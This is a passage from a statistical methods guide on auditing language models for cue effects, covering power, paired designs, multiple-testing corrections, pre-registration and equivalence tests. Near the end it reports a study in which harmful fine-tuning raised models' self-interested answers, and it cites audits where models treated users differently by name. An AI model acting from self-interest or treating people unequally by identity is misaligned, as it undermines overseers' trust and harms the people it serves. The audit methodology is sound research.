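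With an open-weight model, the analyst can also avoid sampling noise by reading the probability of the right option directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with several local models and needed neither repeated answers nor a noise-floor correction. Outside analysts usually can't see the activations of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so they have to rely on repeated answers for those.

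## Sample size and false positives

A small audit can miss a real cue effect, and an audit that runs hundreds of tests will produce some false positives. The risk of missing an effect depends mainly on the design. With 13 questions, a paired design can detect an effect that an error regression would need about 2,600 questions to detect.

### How many questions each design needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Analysts usually aim for 80% in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. An estimate is significant at that level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to clear that bar, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so the smallest effect δ that the test reliably detects is 2.80 standard errors. If the estimate's variance is V/n with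 n questions, then

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

In the first section's example, the outcome of each question varies around its true probability with a variance of 0.21. An error regression with half of the questions in each group compares two averages, each with a variance of 0.21/(n/2). The variance of the difference is 0.84/n, so V is 0.84. Detecting a ten-point cue effect then requires 7.85 × 0.84/0.10², or about 660 resolved questions. If only 5% of users have the cue, as could easily happen in real conversation logs, the number rises to about 3,500.

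For the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, V is the residual variance divided by the variance of the forecasts, 0.2124/0.0425, or about 5. The ten-point cue moves the slope from 1 to 0.94, so detecting it takes about 11,000 questions. The departure from 1 is roughly proportional to the square of the cue effect, so halving the effect multiplies the required sample by about fifteen, which makes small effects impractical to detect.

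A paired design compares the model's answers with each other, not with outcomes, so the only noise is the random variation in those answers. If one answer has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the difference between two answers has a variance of 2 × 4.5² = 40.5, and detecting a five-point effect takes 7.85 × 40.5/25, or about 13 questions.

| Design | 10-point effect | 5-point effect | 1.4-point effect |
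|---|---|---|---|
| Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | 11,000 | 170,000 | 27 million |
| Error regression | 660 | 2,600 | 34,000 |
| Forecasts compared across different questions | 130 | 530 | 6,700 |
| Paired design | 4 | 13 | 160 |

The third row is for an analyst who asks each question once, decides by coin toss whether to add the cue, and compares the average forecasts with and without it, without waiting for outcomes. Here the forecasts vary less than the outcomes do, so this method needs a fifth as many questions as the error regression. It would need more than the regression if nearly all the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because forecasts would then differ widely and outcomes would rarely be surprising. The smallest figures in the last row should each be about two higher, because the formula treats the noise as known, when it has to be estimated from very few questions.

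The figure of 4.5 points per answer comes from Zhong and colleagues, who estimated that chance moved one person's average by 0.45 points over about 100 confidence questions. Other tasks are noisier. The same calculation gives 12 points per answer for estimated ability, so detecting a 1.5-point shift between two users would take about 1,000 questions.

A study that is too small can produce misleading results as well as miss a real effect. If an analyst has 660 resolved questions and the true cue effect is 1.4 points, the standard error is 3.6 points. An estimate must then be more than about 7 points from zero to be significant, and the test will detect the effect only about 7% of the time. Any significant estimate will be at least five times the size of the true effect, and about one in seven will have the wrong sign.

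### When the effect differs between questions

All the figures in the table assume that the cue shifts every question by the same amount. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that drops this assumption, and it works equally well for one model with and without a cue. Let ω be the standard deviation of the true cue effect across questions, σ the noise in one answer and K the number of answers to each prompt:

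n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/K)/δ²

If ω is zero and σ is 4.5 points, detecting a 1.4-point effect takes about 160 questions with one answer per prompt, or about 16 questions with ten answers per prompt. Both designs require roughly 320 answers in total, so the analyst can choose whichever is more convenient.

When the effect varies between questions, collecting more answers per question is a poor substitute for adding questions. If ω is 10 points, detecting the same average effect takes about 560 questions with one answer each, or about 420 with ten. The first plan uses about 1,100 answers and the second more than 8,000. Adding questions is therefore usually better, unless good questions are scarce.

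An analyst can leave ω² out only if the conclusions are limited to the questions asked, as when a company tests the fifty prompts its product sends. If individual effects cancel so that their average is zero, a test of the average can't detect them at any sample size. Effects nearly cancelled in this way for some models given meaningless text. Detecting such effects requires the test of varying effects in the previous section.

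Testing for interactions also requires large samples. To test whether a cue affects calculations more than factual questions, the analyst must estimate two effects, each from half of the data, and subtract one from the other. The difference has four times the variance of a single effect estimated from all the data. Detecting a ten-point difference between two cue effects with an error regression therefore takes about 2,600 resolved questions, four times as many as detecting a ten-point effect.

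### Why the same questions help

Some questions are much harder to forecast than others, and some resolve in surprising ways. Jenkins and Cardei measured how much this matters by splitting the variance of Brier scores for seven models on 40 questions from Manifold. Differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance, and differences between forecasting models explained 0.5%. In two other sets of questions, where a model that knew the outcomes prepared the evidence, these shares were 77% and 3.2% in one set and 61% and 7.5% in the other.

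If two of these models answer the same questions rather than different ones, the variance between questions drops out of the comparison and only 14.3% remains. The variance of the comparison falls by a factor of 99.5/14.3, or about seven, so an analyst needs about a seventh as many questions. For the other two sets, the factors are about five and three.

Jenkins and Cardei point out that the model shares are imprecise because there are only seven models. But pairing should help at least as much in a cue test, because one model's answers with and without an email address are usually more alike than two different models' answers.

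Averaging repeated answers adds to the gain from testing both models on the same problems. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate samples and one answer per problem, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Using the same problems for both reduces that to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

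### Questions that move together

The formulas also assume that questions are independent. Fifty questions about interest rates in the same month are not, because one bad inflation figure could change the answer to all of them. If groups of m questions have errors that correlate at ρ, the variance of their overall average is larger than for independent questions by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

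For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7.

Dependence within groups raises the number of questions a cue test needs when the cue varies between groups, and lowers it when the cue varies within them. Suppose each group of ten questions comes from one user, whose address is the same throughout. The error regression then needs 660 × 3.7, or about 2,400, questions to detect a ten-point effect. If the analyst instead adds the address to five questions in each group and gives every group its own intercept, the shared surprise cancels and the regression needs 660 × 0.7, or about 460.

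Reading tests have the same problem because they ask several questions about one passage. When Miller allowed for this on one such test, DROP, the standard error tripled.

Repeated trials of one task can add almost no information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 comparisons carried about as much information as 38 independent ones.

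### Counting people, not answers

The strength of a claim about a group of people depends on how many people represent the group. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university, in September 2025 and again a year later. Each round had 5,400 answers but only 36 founder names. GPT-4.1 favoured founders with French names over founders with white American names by 0.30 standard deviations in the first round, but didn't favour them in the second. Treating every answer as independent gives a p-value below 0.001 for that change, after correction for testing nine effects. Treating names as the independent units instead gives 0.131, because the comparison involves only six French names and six white American ones.

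The model's preference for founders from elite universities also shrank, with a corrected p-value of 0.029 when answers were the units of analysis and 0.585 when names were. The 0.585 is probably too high, since every name appeared with both kinds of university. A joint test of all nine effects, with names as the units, gave a p-value of 0.005. The model's treatment of founders evidently changed, but the data can't establish which of its preferences changed.

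*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the general point that repeated answers from one model are not like answers from separate participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units.

The identity experiment has enough detail to do that. Let τ₁ and τ₀ be the standard deviations of the lasting differences within two groups of people, σ the noise in one answer and m the number of questions per person. The number of people needed in each group is

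J = 7.85 × (τ₁² + τ₀² + 2σ²/m)/δ²

For confidence, Zhong and colleagues estimate standard deviations of 1.54 points among famous AI people, 0.44 among ordinary people and 4.5 for noise. Detecting a group difference of 1.4 points therefore takes about 12 people per group with 100 questions each. Unlimited questions would only reduce that to 11 people. With ten questions each, the analyst needs 27 people per group but only 270 answers from each group instead of 1,200. The ten-question design works best if different pairs of people get different questions, so that the result doesn't depend on the same ten.

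The number of people limits how small the p-value can be in a permutation test that shuffles the labels "researcher" and "ordinary user" among them. With three people in each group, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, however many questions each person asks. With four in each group, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. The comparison of Askell with two invented Gmail users across 24 models allows only three assignments. Its many answers can show that a model treats her name differently from those two names, but not that it treats researchers differently from other people.

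Cues are sampled as well as prompts, so testing a model on more prompts with one cue can't show how it would respond to another cue for the same group.

### Fourteen hundred tests

Testing 280 identities on five outcomes takes 1,400 tests. If no identity had any effect, an average of 70 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. That average holds even if the tests are related, but related tests tend to produce false positives together, so a single study could have far more or far fewer than 70.

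Suppose an analyst compares researchers with ordinary users on eight tasks and gets the p-values below. Five are under 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
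| 7 | 0.46 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight, and only the first task's p-value falls below that threshold. This limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are related. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same guarantee and sometimes yields more significant results, though not here.

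The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are not real. The threshold for the kth smallest p-value is k × 0.05/8. The analyst finds the largest p-value at or below its own threshold, which is the fourth smallest here, and reports that task and every task with a smaller p-value. The second task therefore counts as a discovery even though its p-value, 0.014, is above its threshold of 0.0125. The limit on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

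A permutation test can account for how closely the tasks are related. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels among users, keeping each user's eight results together, and records the smallest of the eight p-values each time. Suppose the smallest is at or below the second task's p-value of 0.014 in 450 of 10,000 shuffles. The second task's corrected p-value is then 0.045, and it passes at the 0.05 level. If the smallest is at or below the third task's 0.018 in 560 shuffles, that task's corrected p-value is 0.056, and it fails. With eight unrelated tasks, the smallest would have been 0.014 or lower in about 1,070 shuffles, and the second task would have failed too.

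The right correction depends on how much harm an error would do. Bonferroni suits someone who plans to name a person in public, but a researcher choosing identities for a follow-up experiment can tolerate a few false positives.

For 1,400 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000036, which corresponds to about 4.1 standard errors. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about three times as many observations as a single test. There must also be enough resamples to produce p-values below the threshold. Dominus resampled each ForecastBench entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, and no entry could have met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000095 for 527 entries.

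Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives due to chance, but they don't fix faulty comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rate job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white ones. This happened because the way they drew the subset had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the apparent effect of the wording vanished once they compared the same applications. The interval ran from −0.42 to −0.22, so the false result would have survived almost any correction.

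### Choices that nobody counts

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the analyst counts every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for all the comparisons run, not just the ones a user wants to report. But software can't count the prompts an analyst tried earlier and discarded. With five possible cues, four wordings and five outcomes, there are 100 combinations to test. If the tests were independent and no cue had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 99.4%.

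*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) is named for the practice of changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis. This can happen unintentionally, as when someone rewrites a prompt because the answers "look wrong" and stops once they seem right.

Pre-registration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a cue test, the plan should fix the cues, the exact prompts and settings, the outcome, the number of questions and people, the rule for unusable answers and the main comparison. Pre-registration is difficult to enforce with language models because anyone can privately run the whole experiment before registering it.

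Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register a plan and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the plan on the first qualifying model released. They tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations on two tasks with no true effect. The tasks were finding AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020 and judging which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

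The diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would fail to repeat the false effect about 69% of the time. The effect meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which a model guessing at random would do about 31% of the time. Chance can't explain the review result in the same way, since a model that recognised human writing would find no AI text.

A hidden conditioning result that fails to repeat on the next model may still be true, because real cue effects also differ between models, as the changed order of famous people on GLM-5.2 showed. It is better to check a claim about one model with new questions on that model, ideally questions that someone else has kept from the analyst.

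Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took this approach when measuring how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In a first run covering seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest showed one of the clearest changes, with the share of acceptable answers falling by about 18 points (interval about 7 to 30). Kaplan then wrote new questions for self-interest and measured a fall of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a behaviour is chosen for its clear first result, and the first estimate was also imprecise.

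### Named in advance or found by search

A p-value of 0.004 is strong evidence for one hypothesis chosen beforehand, but weak evidence when it is the best result of 527 tests, since about two results that extreme would occur by chance if no entry had any effect. In Dominus, no ForecastBench entry beat the market price after correction for multiple testing. The two that came closest were a system from Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus interprets both p-values without correction because other people had already singled out those entries.

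That argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers had chosen as its human standard. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute mentioned in July because it ranked so high on the leaderboard. Many of the questions behind that ranking were presumably also in Dominus's August data. A hypothesis suggested by the data should be tested on new data, which for Cassi would mean only questions that resolved after July.

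The same rule applies to a famous name. An analyst who decides to test a researcher after seeing that name at the top of a ranking must either correct for the other 279 identities or ask new questions. No correction is needed if the analyst chose the researcher before seeing any answers.

### Showing that an effect is small

A nonsignificant result does not show that a cue has no effect. Suppose a paired design with 13 questions gives an estimated effect of 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The data are then compatible with effects from −3 to +4 points.

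An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is an effect large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it. The analyst sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses: that the effect is at least that large in the positive direction, and that it is at least that large in the negative direction. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the claim that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

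If the true effect is zero, a test with 80% power and a margin of Δ needs

n = 8.56 × V/Δ²

A paired design with 4.5 points of noise needs about 350 questions to rule out an effect larger than a one-point margin. Ruling out an effect of a given size takes slightly more data than detecting an effect of that size.

Vohra and Ravikiran audited AI judgments in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones when models rated applications one at a time, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. An equivalence test ruled out an effect as large as 0.090, a margin set in advance to match an effect published in an earlier study of charitable aid. There may well be a small advantage for Black applicants, but it is probably smaller than the published one.

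When models ranked four applicants side by side, the first sample was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 12,000 places in the rankings to the sample and could exclude a penalty larger than 0.052. They disclose that they decided to enlarge the sample after seeing the first estimate. In triage, the smallest penalty they could reliably detect was 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remains possible there.

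They also tested their method by planting known differences in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but its interval for a planted difference of 0.10 included zero. An analyst can run the same test on a cue experiment by adding a few points to one group's recorded forecasts and checking whether the analysis detects them. To check for false positives, the analyst can compare two sets of answers to identical prompts. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models, and the 95% interval for self-interest wrongly excluded zero in two of them, which matches the expected 5%.

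Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result fits inside a wide enough one. In Facchini's audit, the preference for elite universities does not change significantly by name, but the change can't be shown to be small either. The data exclude a change of 0.20 standard deviations but not one of 0.10, and Facchini had not specified these tests in advance.

An equivalence result also covers only the settings tested. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 1.2 points compared with a version trained on correct advice (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). This difference would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate fell by 30 points.
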